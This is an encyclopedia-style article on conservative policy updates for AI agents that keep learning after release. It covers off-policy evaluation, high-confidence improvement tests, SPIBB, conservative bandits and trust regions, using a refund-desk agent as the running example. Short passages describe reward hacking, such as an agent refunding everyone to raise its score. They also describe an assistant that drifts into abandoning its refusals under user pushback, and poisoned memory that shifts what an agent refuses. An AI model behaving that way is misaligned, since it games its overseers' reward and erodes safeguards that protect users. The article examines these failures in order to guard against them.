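# Conservative policy updates for AI agents that learn in deployment

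## What it means to update an agent while people depend on it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes a situation, takes an action and observes what follows. Most agents acquire their behaviour before release, but some keep changing afterwards, while customers or patients rely on them. A change for the worse can then cause harm before anyone has studied it. A conservative policy update is a change that designers limit in some way to contain that harm. The older methods come from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward. Newer methods come from companies that build products on language models.

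An online shop might use a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent can give a refund, ask for a photograph, refuse, or pass the case to a member of staff. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action, given what it observes. The policy is often a neural network, and it usually gives a probability for each action. If a customer complains but has no receipt, the agent might give a refund 10% of the time and ask for more evidence the other 90%. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, on a scale the shop has chosen. The *return* is the total reward over one conversation, and a policy's average return is the usual measure of how good it is.

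The *baseline policy* is the policy now in use, and the shop judges any replacement against it. An *update* is any lasting change to the agent's behaviour. In a language-model agent, an update may change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its *harness* (the instructions, memory, skills, tools and workflow around the model that shape what it does).

### Three ways of learning after release

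*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for language-model agents, describes all of this learning with one formula. An update rule U replaces the pair (θ, s) with U(θ, s, e), where θ is the weights, s is the stored state of the harness and e is the experience gathered so far. Systems differ in which of the two, θ or s, U may change and how often.

Some systems update their weights while in use, as they learn from experience. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft began doing this in 2021 with the program that assigns drivers to riders. The program revised its estimates from the outcomes of real matches, and Lyft credited it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Language models have started to do something similar in the laboratory. In *Language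 Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers and let it edit the weights behind its mistakes. Its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

Periodic retraining leaves the model unchanged between rounds. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected records of play on the users' side, had the model extract lessons from them, trained those lessons into the weights on a central server and deployed the new version to play again. In two text-based puzzle games, the success rate rose from round to round. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the usual interval between updates to deployed language models as weeks to months. The coding-tool company Cursor has cut it to hours, which brings periodic retraining close to live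 learning.

The remaining way to update an agent is to change the harness and leave the weights alone. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on simulated bank customers, a setting close to the refund desk. After each conversation, their agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule that it could look up next time. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory, and to 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after a failure. All three researchers work for a company that sells such memory systems, but the benchmark grades success by checking the final state of a database, which leaves little room for generous scoring. Between trials, the agent that learned only whether it had succeeded kept 88% of the tasks it had solved. The rest were *regressions*, tasks that the earlier version handled and the later one failed,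 though some may be ordinary variation between runs.

### The argument for never stopping

The risk of updating an agent can be worth taking because a frozen policy can perform worse as the world around it changes. Behdin and colleagues identify four sources of change, all of which affect the refund desk. The agent's own actions cause some of it. Once customers discover that writing "arrived damaged" gets them a quick refund, more of them write it. Other changes come from outside, such as the January wave of unwanted presents. Goals change when the shop stops refunding sale items, so behaviour that earned reward last month no longer should. Finally, the agent encounters new situations, including rare and very costly events that it may treat as impossible.

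The argument depends on two conditions, which the paper together calls measurable deployment. The agent must be too limited, in capacity or in training, to reach a policy that is best in every situation it will meet, and a trustworthy reward signal must keep arriving after release. When both conditions hold, no policy the agent can reach is final, so the best agent keeps adjusting. The argument does not apply if either condition fails; the paper's example is a checkers program that has provably solved the game. Under the usual practice, which the paper calls train-then-fix, performance follows a sawtooth pattern. It decays until it crosses a threshold that people have set, someone retrains the system, and the decay begins again. In a simulation of a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while a policy that continued learning maintained its performance.

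An engineer can test a fixed policy at length and list its failures before release, which seems a good reason to keep it fixed. The paper argues that fixed policies either decay unsafely or need people to step in, and that both carry risks. A shop's agent that still applies last year's refund rules, for example, treats some people unfairly. But the argument shows only that keeping a policy fixed is risky, and leaves open whether unattended learning is less so. The paper's practical advice also conflicts. It recommends a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves, but it also recommends treating saved models as evolving objects rather than as versions, which could leave engineers without an earlier version to return to.

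The condition about trustworthy reward is harder to meet than it sounds. If the shop rewards its agent for satisfied customers, the agent can earn a high score by refunding everyone. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A policy that never stops learning has more time to find ways to do this.

### Why most language models ship frozen

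Most language models have been deployed with fixed weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the standard sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen, users get the same model that testers evaluated, and test results stay valid until the next version. Learning during deployment removes that assurance. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Most people who push back against a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to give in when users push back. After thousands of conversations, the original refusal tests no longer describe the model's behavior, even though nobody attacked it.

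*Catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities as a network learns new ones, is a technical obstacle too. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives it as the reason current language models are largely static. New learning can also erase the effects of safety training, which are stored in the same weights. The learning signal is another difficulty. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on a changing series of tasks and found that online reinforcement learning adapted best to new facts but was sensitive to noisy reward. Methods that rewrote the prompt adapted quickly but then did worse on later tasks.

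Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of updating a released model is lost certification. Such a model gathers benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals, each of which refers to one exact file. An ordinary weight update produces a different file, so the work must be repeated. Compressed models store rounded weights, and the researchers write new knowledge into the rounding gap as a separate file. Subtracting that file restores the release bit for bit, which makes *rollback*, the return to a previous version, exact. Exact rollback does not make the update safe. The researchers say the old test results do not carry over to the updated model, and scores on a common test of everyday reasoning fell by 13.7 points over one series of updates.

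An agent can also change while its weights are frozen, through what it stores in memory. The Oxford essay distinguishes memory from continual learning because an operator can delete a bad document but cannot reliably remove a bad habit from the weights. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that a poisoned memory can spread errors from one session to the next, and that repeated changes to stored state can shift what an agent refuses, all after the model has passed its safety evaluation. Deleting a bad entry is easy only once someone has found it. Until then, it can harm a customer as much as a fault in the weights would, for example by causing the agent to wrongly deny a refund.

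### Four kinds of harm

"Safe" can refer to several different promises, and a method that keeps one may break another.

The most common guarantee is that the new policy's *average return* will be no lower than the baseline's, or will be lower only with some small probability. This guarantee allows any amount of harm to some customers as long as others gain enough.

A second promise limits the *total loss during learning*. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss as regret, the gap between the reward an agent can expect to collect and what a reference policy would collect from the same starting point. The reference policy in this paper is a human mentor. A good algorithm keeps total regret growing more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose the refund agent loses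 1,000 points of reward in its first month and then matches the staff for good. Its average loss shrinks towards zero over the years, but that does not undo the harm to customers in the first month.

Designers can also cap the rate of forbidden events, such as refunds to fraudsters. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven versions of such a cap. A loose and popular one limits the expected total over an episode, so several careful steps can offset a careless one. Another limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The strictest require every step to stay within the limit with probability one. Even a step-by-step rule can allow violations while the agent learns. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) doesn't let a step under the limit offset one over it, but it permits violations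 during exploration and bounds their sum.

The last case is the *single irreversible event*. As Plaut and colleagues put it, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem named "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward for ever, the other to low reward for ever, and nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes them. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here, which is why nearly all the guarantees in learning theory assume that an agent can recover from any error. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the obstacle as learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them. To do that, the agent needs either prior knowledge of what is safe or somebody to ask.

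These promises can diverge widely. Suppose the shop awards 1 point for a settled complaint, 0 for an unsettled one and minus 50 for a payment to a fraudster.

| In 10,000 conversations | Baseline | Updated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints settled | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Payments to fraudsters | 2 | 10 |
| Total reward | 6,900 | 7,500 |
| Average return | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The update raises the average by about 9% and makes fraud five times as common. The chance of at least one fraudulent payment in 1,000 conversations rises from 18% to 63%. A trial of 500 conversations before release would probably not reveal the increase, since about 60% of such trials would contain no fraudulent payments.

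*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports a similar result from running an agent through repeated upgrades of its components. Installing every upgrade unchecked gave the highest final success rate, 72.9%, compared with 65.5% with no upgrades, but unsafe activations increased. Checking each upgrade first, with rollback available, eliminated unsafe activations and gave a success rate of 67.4%. The 5.5-point gap between checked and unchecked upgrades was not statistically significant, though checking probably does lower the success rate.

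### Measuring the size of a change

Many methods limit how far an update may move the policy, which requires a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. In the earlier example of a complaint without a receipt, the baseline pays 10% of the time and the updated policy pays 20% of the time.

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. The probability of paying rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and the probability of not paying fell from 0.9 to 0.8, so the total variation is 0.1. *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* multiplies each outcome's new probability by the natural logarithm of new over old, then adds the results. Here that is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044. Swapping old and new changes the KL divergence to 0.037 but leaves the total variation the same.

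Unlike total variation, KL divergence depends heavily on how rare an action used to be. If the probability of paying rises from 0.1% to 10.1%, total variation is still 0.1, but KL divergence is 0.37, more than eight times as large as before. If the baseline never paid, KL divergence is infinite. A limit on KL divergence therefore discourages updates that make a very rare action common. A *trust region* is a limit of this kind on how far one update may move the policy from its predecessor. KL divergence can also be a training objective. Dong and colleagues train their model to reduce its KL divergence from a copy that has the extracted lessons in its context.

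Neither measure reflects the consequences of an action. If we count only whether a conversation ends in a payment to a fraudster, the fivefold increase in the table gives a total variation of 0.0008 and a KL divergence of about the same size. Both values are below almost any practical limit.

### Where a brake can sit

Designers can check an update before release by replaying old failures to look for regressions, or by estimating from stored records how the new policy would have done, as a 2015 study of digital marketing did. US regulators let makers of learning medical devices seek approval in advance for a class of future updates. Designers can also limit the size of an update with a trust region, a method first used on simulated robots and later on language models.

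A safeguard on *each action* works while the agent is running, however the last update changed its policy. It may be a *shield*, a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces actions that break a safety rule, as in experiments from 2018. It may also be a person who approves risky moves, which researchers tried on Atari games in 2017. Google's data centres went from a system that advised operators on cooling to one that controlled it directly. If an agent rewrites its own instructions, an *approval gate*, which holds a step until a person or a test approves it, can apply to those edits as well as to actions.

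Finally, a company can limit the number of people exposed to an update. In a *canary release*, it sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases that share only if nothing gets worse. A canary release can still miss problems, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and then withdrew.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends combining several of these brakes and acknowledges that this delays useful improvements. It suggests varying the strictness with the stakes, so that an agent which can move money waits longer than one which only reads. How long to wait depends on the harm in question. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the updated policy, it will pay a fraudster about once in ten days, instead of ten times a day under a full release. This limits the damage, but the chance that the first week passes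 with no such payment is about one half, so a manager who widens the release after a week without one has learned very little about fraud.

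## Testing a new policy on old records: the 2015 digital marketing study

Even a small live trial exposes some customers to an update that may be bad. With stored records, a company can evaluate the update before any customer encounters it. The shop with the refund agent already has thousands of conversations on file, each with the agent's actions and the reward that followed. A new policy would have acted differently in some of them, so the shop must estimate how much reward that policy would have earned, without running it. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) turned such an estimate into a release test and tried it on a system that chooses advertisements for website visitors.

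The user sets a floor for the average return and an error probability δ. The algorithm then returns either a new policy or "no solution found". The probability that it returns a policy whose true average return is below the floor is at most δ. In the experiments, the floor was an estimate of the baseline's own return and δ was 5%. If the algorithm finds no solution, the baseline stays in use, so a new policy is not adopted when there is too little evidence for it. An ordinary learning algorithm always returns its best guess, even when few records support it.

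The promise concerns the average only, so the refund update that made fraud five times as common would pass this test, given enough records.

### One candidate, one test

The algorithm uses one fifth of the records to choose a candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it. It splits the records because a search through many policies will find some that did well by luck. If the shop tested two bad candidates on the same records, and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could reach 10%. A search covers far more than two candidates, so the algorithm chooses a single one before it uses the test records.

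For each policy it considers, the algorithm uses the training records to predict the lower bound the test would give. Among the policies it expects to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return as the candidate. When there are few records, this search tends to overfit, so the candidate looks excellent on the training records and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues counter this by mixing the candidate with the baseline. If the baseline takes an action 40% of the time and the two are mixed equally, the new probability must lie between 20% and 70%. The algorithm sets the proportions by trying several on different parts of the training records.

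### Weighting the old records

*Importance weighting* re-weights records made by one policy to estimate how another would have done. Each record is a whole episode, such as one conversation. The algorithm multiplies the episode's return R by one ratio for every action in it:

R × π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T)

Here s is what the agent observed at a step, a is the action it took, b is the baseline policy, π is the new policy, and T is the number of steps. The product is the *importance-weighted return*. Thomas and colleagues first rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1.

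For the complaint without a receipt, the new policy raised the chance of payment from 10% to 20%. Each record with a payment therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.1, or 2, and each record without one gets 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Payments make up a tenth of the records, but after weighting they count for a fifth, as they would have under the new policy. This makes the estimate right on average, and the shop needs no model of how customers behave. If the new policy takes actions that the baseline never took, no record shows what they earn, so the estimate is too low, which is an error on the cautious side.

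The estimate can vary widely. If the new policy is much more likely than the old one to take the recorded actions at several steps of an episode, that episode gets a very large weight, and a few such episodes can dominate the average. The test therefore compares the floor with a lower bound on the new policy's return, not with the estimate itself.

### Three lower bounds

Thomas and colleagues calculate the lower bound in three ways. A *concentration inequality* makes no assumption about the shape of the data. The algorithm caps every weighted return at some value c, which can only lower the average, and then subtracts two penalties:

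average of capped returns − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of test episodes and s is the standard deviation of the capped returns. The algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the test records to choose c.

*Student's t-test* subtracts only a multiple of s/√n. It assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a bell curve, which is reasonable with many episodes. With 1,000 episodes, a standard deviation of 1, a cap of 10 and δ at 5%, the t-test subtracts about 0.05 and the concentration inequality about 0.17. On a scale from 0 to 1, that gap is often large enough to change whether a policy passes.

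The *bootstrap* estimates the spread by drawing 2,000 random sets from the records, with repeats, and computing the average of each. The algorithm then takes a value near the bottom of the sorted averages, with a correction for bias and skew. The t-test and the bootstrap can both have a higher error rate than the user chose, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use them "semi-safe". They add that medical researchers routinely rely on this kind of bootstrap.

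The study compared the three methods by drawing samples from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns, and computing 95% lower bounds in 100,000 trials. A well-calibrated bound should be too high 5% of the time. The bootstrap stayed near 5% at every sample size from 20 to 2,000. The t-test began below 5% and approached it as the samples grew. The concentration inequality's bound was never too high, which made it stricter than the user required, since the user had agreed to accept a 5% error rate. With a bound this strict, good policies keep failing the test until the company has collected more records.

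### What the experiments found

In the simplest experiment, an agent had to cross a four-by-four grid from corner to corner, losing a point at each step. The second task, mountain car, is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. For the marketing task, the researchers used real data from a Fortune 20 company to optimise which advertisements its website showed to each visitor.

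The mountain car results show most clearly how much data the cautious tests needed. With 50 episodes, the concentration inequality never approved a change. It could approve an improvement with 900 episodes, or with 400 when the algorithm also mixed the candidate policy with the baseline. The t-test needed fewer episodes, and the bootstrap needed the fewest. With 5,000 episodes, all three led to an optimal policy. Even the concentration inequality, the strictest of the three, was practical by the standards of the time. On the grid problem, conservative policy iteration, a 2002 method, would have needed more episodes than the plots could show to make a single change.

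Thomas and colleagues also ran the test repeatedly, in an algorithm they named Daedalus after the father who told Icarus to be careful. It runs the best approved policy, collects a new batch of episodes and tests again. With the bootstrap, it could guarantee an improvement after as few as 50 episodes. After 200 episodes of mountain car, a single test with the t-test or bootstrap gave an average return of about 0.6, while repeated testing gave between 0.7 and 0.86. The returns were higher because each approved policy produced records of better behaviour for the next test. On the marketing task, the researchers increased the batches from 50 to 500 episodes so that the run could collect enough data for the concentration inequality.

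No bad policy passed in the grid or marketing experiments, and fewer than 0.6% did in mountain car, against the 5% allowed. These rates are reassuring, but the marketing result averages only ten runs, and the researchers scored its policies on 20,000 simulated episodes rather than live visitors' responses. The experiments also used a version of Daedalus that keeps old test records for later tests. By the second change of policy, those records have already influenced which candidate is tested. Thomas and colleagues considered the resulting bias small compared with the benefit of a larger test set, but the strict guarantee then covers only the period up to the first change.

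### The 2017 correction

The original paper understated the risk of repeating the test, putting the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ, with a maximum of 1, and credited Dohyun P. Kim with finding the mistake. With δ at 5%, the corrected bound is 50% after ten rounds, compared with 10% in the published version, and it reaches 100% after twenty rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

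The true risk may be lower than kδ, which adds up the chances of error over k rounds. If the rounds were independent, the risk would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or about 40% after ten rounds with δ = 0.05. But the rounds share training records, so they are not independent, and Thomas left open whether the lower figure holds.

A company can correct for repeated testing by dividing its error allowance among the tests. If the shop updates its agent weekly and accepts a 5% chance of a bad release in a year, each test gets a δ of about 0.1%. Because δ appears only inside a logarithm in the concentration inequality, each test needs about twice as many records as a single test at 5%. The shop has to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

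*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes an algorithm that replaces a search engine's ranking policy only when the lower bound on the new policy's return is at least as high as the upper bound on the current policy's. This is stricter than a fixed floor. But the proof limits the chance of a wrong replacement to 2δ at any one moment, and the algorithm checks after every search, so the chance of at least one wrong replacement over many searches can exceed 2δ. The algorithm also tests each policy on the records that trained it, which the one-fifth split was meant to prevent.

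### Copying the baseline where records are thin

The 2015 test accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole, so a bad guess about a few situations can make it reject a policy that is better in all the others. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces SPIBB, a method that decides situation by situation. SPIBB counts how often each pair of state (the situation the agent observes) and action appears in the records. If the count is below N∧, a threshold the user sets, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability for that action in that state. SPIBB is free to optimise the probabilities for all other pairs.

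Suppose the shop has 1,000 records of customers with a broken kettle and no receipt. The baseline asked for a photograph in 600, refused in 250, paid in 100 and called a member of staff in 50. With a threshold of 80 records, the new policy must keep calling staff 5% of the time, because 50 records are too few to justify changing that rate. It can give the other 95% to whichever of the remaining actions did best, such as asking for a photograph.

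The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return falls short of the baseline's by no more than ζ:

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2 / N∧) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)) − (predicted return of new policy − predicted return of baseline)

V is the largest possible return, γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The possible shortfall is an error term minus the improvement predicted by a model of the environment, which the algorithm estimates from the records. The error term shrinks as the threshold rises, but a threshold set too high leaves the algorithm nothing to optimise.

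In the main experiment, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid on which it moved in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline earned 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a random set of records, used each of several methods to train a policy on it, and measured the results. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported both the overall average and the average of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning from records beat the baseline on average but quite often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records, so a lucky outcome made them look better than they were. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, with slight exceptions when the threshold was low and there were only ten episodes. The 2015 method was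 close to safe but performed well below the best possible policy.

The theorem's bound is too loose to explain this success. For a grid of 25 states and four actions, with γ at 0.95, δ at 5% and a threshold of 20, the error term is about 128, while returns cannot exceed 1. Reducing the error term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million. The evidence for SPIBB at practical thresholds is therefore experimental. It includes tests in random 50-state environments, where only the SPIBB methods stayed safe when the baseline was already very good. When the baseline was poor and records were few, SPIBB was too cautious and simpler methods did better.

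A hard threshold treats 79 records as ignorance and 80 as knowledge. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget ε for each state x:

Σₐ e(x, a) × |π(a|x) − b(a|x)| ≤ ε

The factor e(x, a) measures uncertainty about an action and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records of that action. Moving probability between two actions with 100 records each therefore uses up the budget ten times as fast as moving it between two with 10,000 each. In the researchers' experiments, the softer version beat the original in both average return and safety, but its general guarantee is looser and needs an extra assumption.

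Both versions need the baseline's probabilities, which are unknown if the shop's staff handled the old complaints. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes estimate them from how often each action occurs in the records (*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, 2020). They prove that the guarantee still holds, with an additional error that shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

### A running budget for experiments

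These tests judge a policy before release and do not limit what a company loses while it tries new actions. Wu, Shariff and colleagues study that loss in *Conservative Bandits* (2016). They use a *bandit* problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and each choice has no effect on later ones. At every moment, the total expected reward so far must be at least a share 1 − α of what the baseline action would have earned. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 10%. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to a budget. An untried action might earn nothing, which would use 0.45 of that budget, so the agent must play the baseline nine times before its first experiment. With α at 1%, it must play the baseline 99 times. As evidence grows that an action is good, trying it uses less of the budget. Wu and colleagues prove that the constraint holds with high probability and that it adds a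 fixed extra loss, proportional to 1/α, to the usual loss from learning. In their simulations with α at 10%, the cautious algorithm eventually did nearly as well as an unconstrained one.

A conversation is harder to handle than a bandit problem, because early actions affect later ones. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget at once. If an experimental reply has angered a customer, even the baseline may do badly for the rest of the conversation. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the agent must earn the required share of reward in every round. This protects each customer better, but the agent can no longer build up a budget for a risky experiment.

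### Why long outputs break the weights

The grid has four actions and episodes of at most ten steps. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and one answer may take hundreds of steps. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the baseline to produce each token of an answer, the weight after 100 tokens is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. In a test set of 4,000 records, that one answer could add 3.4 to an average whose true value cannot exceed 1.

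Such an answer is very rare because the weights must average 1. More realistically, the ratio at each step is 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. The useful measure is then the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision.

| Tokens in the answer | Largest possible weight | Effective share of the records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 91% |
| 100 | 13,800 | 37% |
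| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 0.005% |

At 1,000 tokens, 100,000 old records are about as informative as five records from the new policy. The 2015 test would return "no solution found" almost every time. It would not start approving bad policies, because the concentration inequality caps the huge weights.

Measurements on real models are worse than this calculation suggests. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, collected answers to 4,961 user prompts from five versions of a chatbot and tried to rank the versions using the records of one. They included an exact copy of the recorded model, whose weights should all equal 1. Its effective sample size was 26%, probably because recomputing the probabilities afterwards does not reproduce the original ones. For the versions that differed, it was under 1%. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the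 method ordered pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The remaining problem was coverage. Re-weighting cannot supply answers that are missing from the records, and only 19% to 49% of the recorded answers were of a kind that the other versions typically produce.

The same variance can disrupt training. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) describes an agent whose importance weights on formatting tokens began to vary widely around step 245. After step 250, the agent increasingly failed to follow the required output format. Part of the proposed remedy is to use one weight per turn of the conversation instead of one per token.

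### Why counting fails, and what can replace it

SPIBB avoids these products of ratios, but it needs data with many visits to the same state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages of ten tokens. Almost every conversation is new, so almost every count is zero or one. SPIBB therefore copies the baseline everywhere, which makes the update safe but leaves the policy unchanged.

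Designers can make counting and weighting workable again by describing the agent's behaviour more coarsely. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) ignores the exact wording and treats each turn as a choice of tool and style. The researchers capped weights at 50, and at most 0.29% of the weights reached the cap. But they had only 23 sessions, and they do not claim to estimate the value of a whole course of coaching. The shop could similarly treat each of its agent's decisions as a choice among four actions. If no ratio exceeds 2, the weight for five decisions is at most 32. The shop should store each probability when the agent decides, because recomputed probabilities performed so badly. An evaluation based only on the four actions would miss any harm in the wording, such as a refusal that misstates the customer's rights.

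Another option is to count similar states together. Laroche and colleagues did this for a simulated helicopter, where nearby positions and speeds call for similar actions. Their method improved on the baseline, while ordinary learning did significantly worse than the baseline. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) applies a related idea to text, where people have rated an old model's answers but not a new model's. An automatic judge scores the new answers, and the method corrects the judge's errors using the human ratings of old answers with similar meanings. On one set of human preferences, it estimated GPT-4's win rate to within 0.05 on average, compared with 0.41 for importance weighting. The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on texts with similar meanings. This is doubtful for a refund agent, since "we will refund £20" and "we will refund £200" are nearly the same sentence.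 Xiang and colleagues limit the method to single answers and leave conversations to future work.

For whole conversations, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment on old records and lets the new agent act inside it. This avoids the ratios, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulation is. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to put valid error margins around such simulated results, with tests on inventory, robotics and medical data. Its correction re-weights real episodes, so it would probably have the same difficulty with long texts.

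The simplest solution is to run the new model on old prompts, since generating text costs much less than grading it. Landesberg and Narayan did this with a cheap automatic judge that they had calibrated against a stronger model. They ordered pairs of versions correctly 94% of the time. They recommend checking the judge again for each new version with 50 to 200 trusted labels. In their experiment, this check caught a deliberately unhelpful version that the judge had overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

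In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), including Thomas, apply the 2015 procedure to newly generated answers. They train a language model on part of the prompts, have it answer the rest, and score those answers with a second model trained to recognise harm. If an upper bound on average harm exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the developer can go back to the earlier model. They report that this produced safe models with high probability in tests on three small language models. As in 2015, the procedure holds back data, tests one candidate and blocks its release without enough evidence. However, the guarantee now covers the harm model's score, which may differ from the harm itself. New answers to old prompts also show only what the agent would write next, not how a customer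 would reply.

### When customers respond to the update

All guarantees based on old records assume that the environment is *stationary*, meaning that its rules stay the same after release. Thomas and colleagues warn that their probabilities are only approximate otherwise, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason. Daily retraining helps with outside changes, such as a new season, but not with changes that the new policy itself will cause.

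Suppose the shop considers paying every "arrived damaged" claim immediately, and 1% of such payments in its records went to fraudsters. With the same rewards as before, 1 point for an honest claim and minus 50 for a fraudulent one, the policy should earn an average of 0.49 points per claim. If word spreads and the share of fraud rises to 3%, the average falls to minus 0.53. The shop cannot predict this from its records, because they cover customers' behaviour under the old policy. More of these records would only narrow the error margin around 0.49, and a smaller δ would not help either, since δ accounts for bad luck in sampling and not for changes in behaviour.

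Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating their check of the judge in each new period, which would catch some changes after release. But even 200 labelled payments would contain only about two frauds at the old rate and six at the new one, a difference that could fairly often arise by chance. A test on old records can therefore reject many bad updates at no risk to customers, but it cannot predict how people will respond to a policy that is new to them.

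## Limiting the size of each update: trust regions from simulated robots to language models

The more a new policy differs from the old one, the less useful the old records are for judging it. Designers can therefore limit how much each update changes the policy. Researchers developed this approach on simulated robots and later used it to train language models.

### Why records only predict similar policies

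Suppose the shop's agent seldom asks for photographs, but did well in the few conversations where it asked. Under a new policy, it asks every time. Most conversations then reach a situation that is almost absent from the records, in which the customer has sent a photograph and the agent must decide what to do with it. If the agent asks only slightly more often under the new policy, most conversations still pass through familiar situations.

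Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, expressed this as an equation. The *advantage* A(s, a) of an action is the extra return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. For any two policies:

new return − old return = (1 / (1 − γ)) × average of A(s, a) over the new policy's situations and actions

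As before, γ is the discount factor. The equation is exact, but it averages over situations that the new policy visits, and the records contain only those that the old policy visited. Practical methods average over the old situations instead, which gives a *surrogate*, an estimate of the true change in return. *Safe Policy Iteration* shows that this works when the two policies lead to similar situations, as similar policies always do.

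### Conservative policy iteration

The usual way to improve a policy was to estimate the value of every action and switch completely to the one with the highest estimate. Kakade and Langford point out that if the estimates are wrong by up to e, this switch can lower the return by as much as 2γe / (1 − γ). With returns between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and an error of only 0.01, this bound is 1.98, almost twice the full range of returns.

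Their alternative, *conservative policy iteration*, mixes a small share α of a candidate policy into the old one:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × candidate's probability

They proved a lower bound on the improvement:

improvement ≥ (α / (1 − γ)) × (𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)))

Here 𝔸 is the candidate's average advantage in the situations the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of its expected advantage in any one situation. For small α, the expected gain grows in proportion to α, while the penalty grows with α². The surrogate can be wrong only when the candidate chooses a second time, in a situation its earlier choice may have brought about. If the candidate makes 1% of decisions, it makes both of any two given decisions only once in 10,000 times.

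The guarantee requires very slow learning. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and an average advantage of 0.1, the recommended α is 0.00025, so the candidate makes one decision in 4,000. The guaranteed improvement is 0.00125. The method also assumes the agent can restart from situations the designer chooses. A simulator allows this, but the shop cannot return an angry customer to the start of a conversation.

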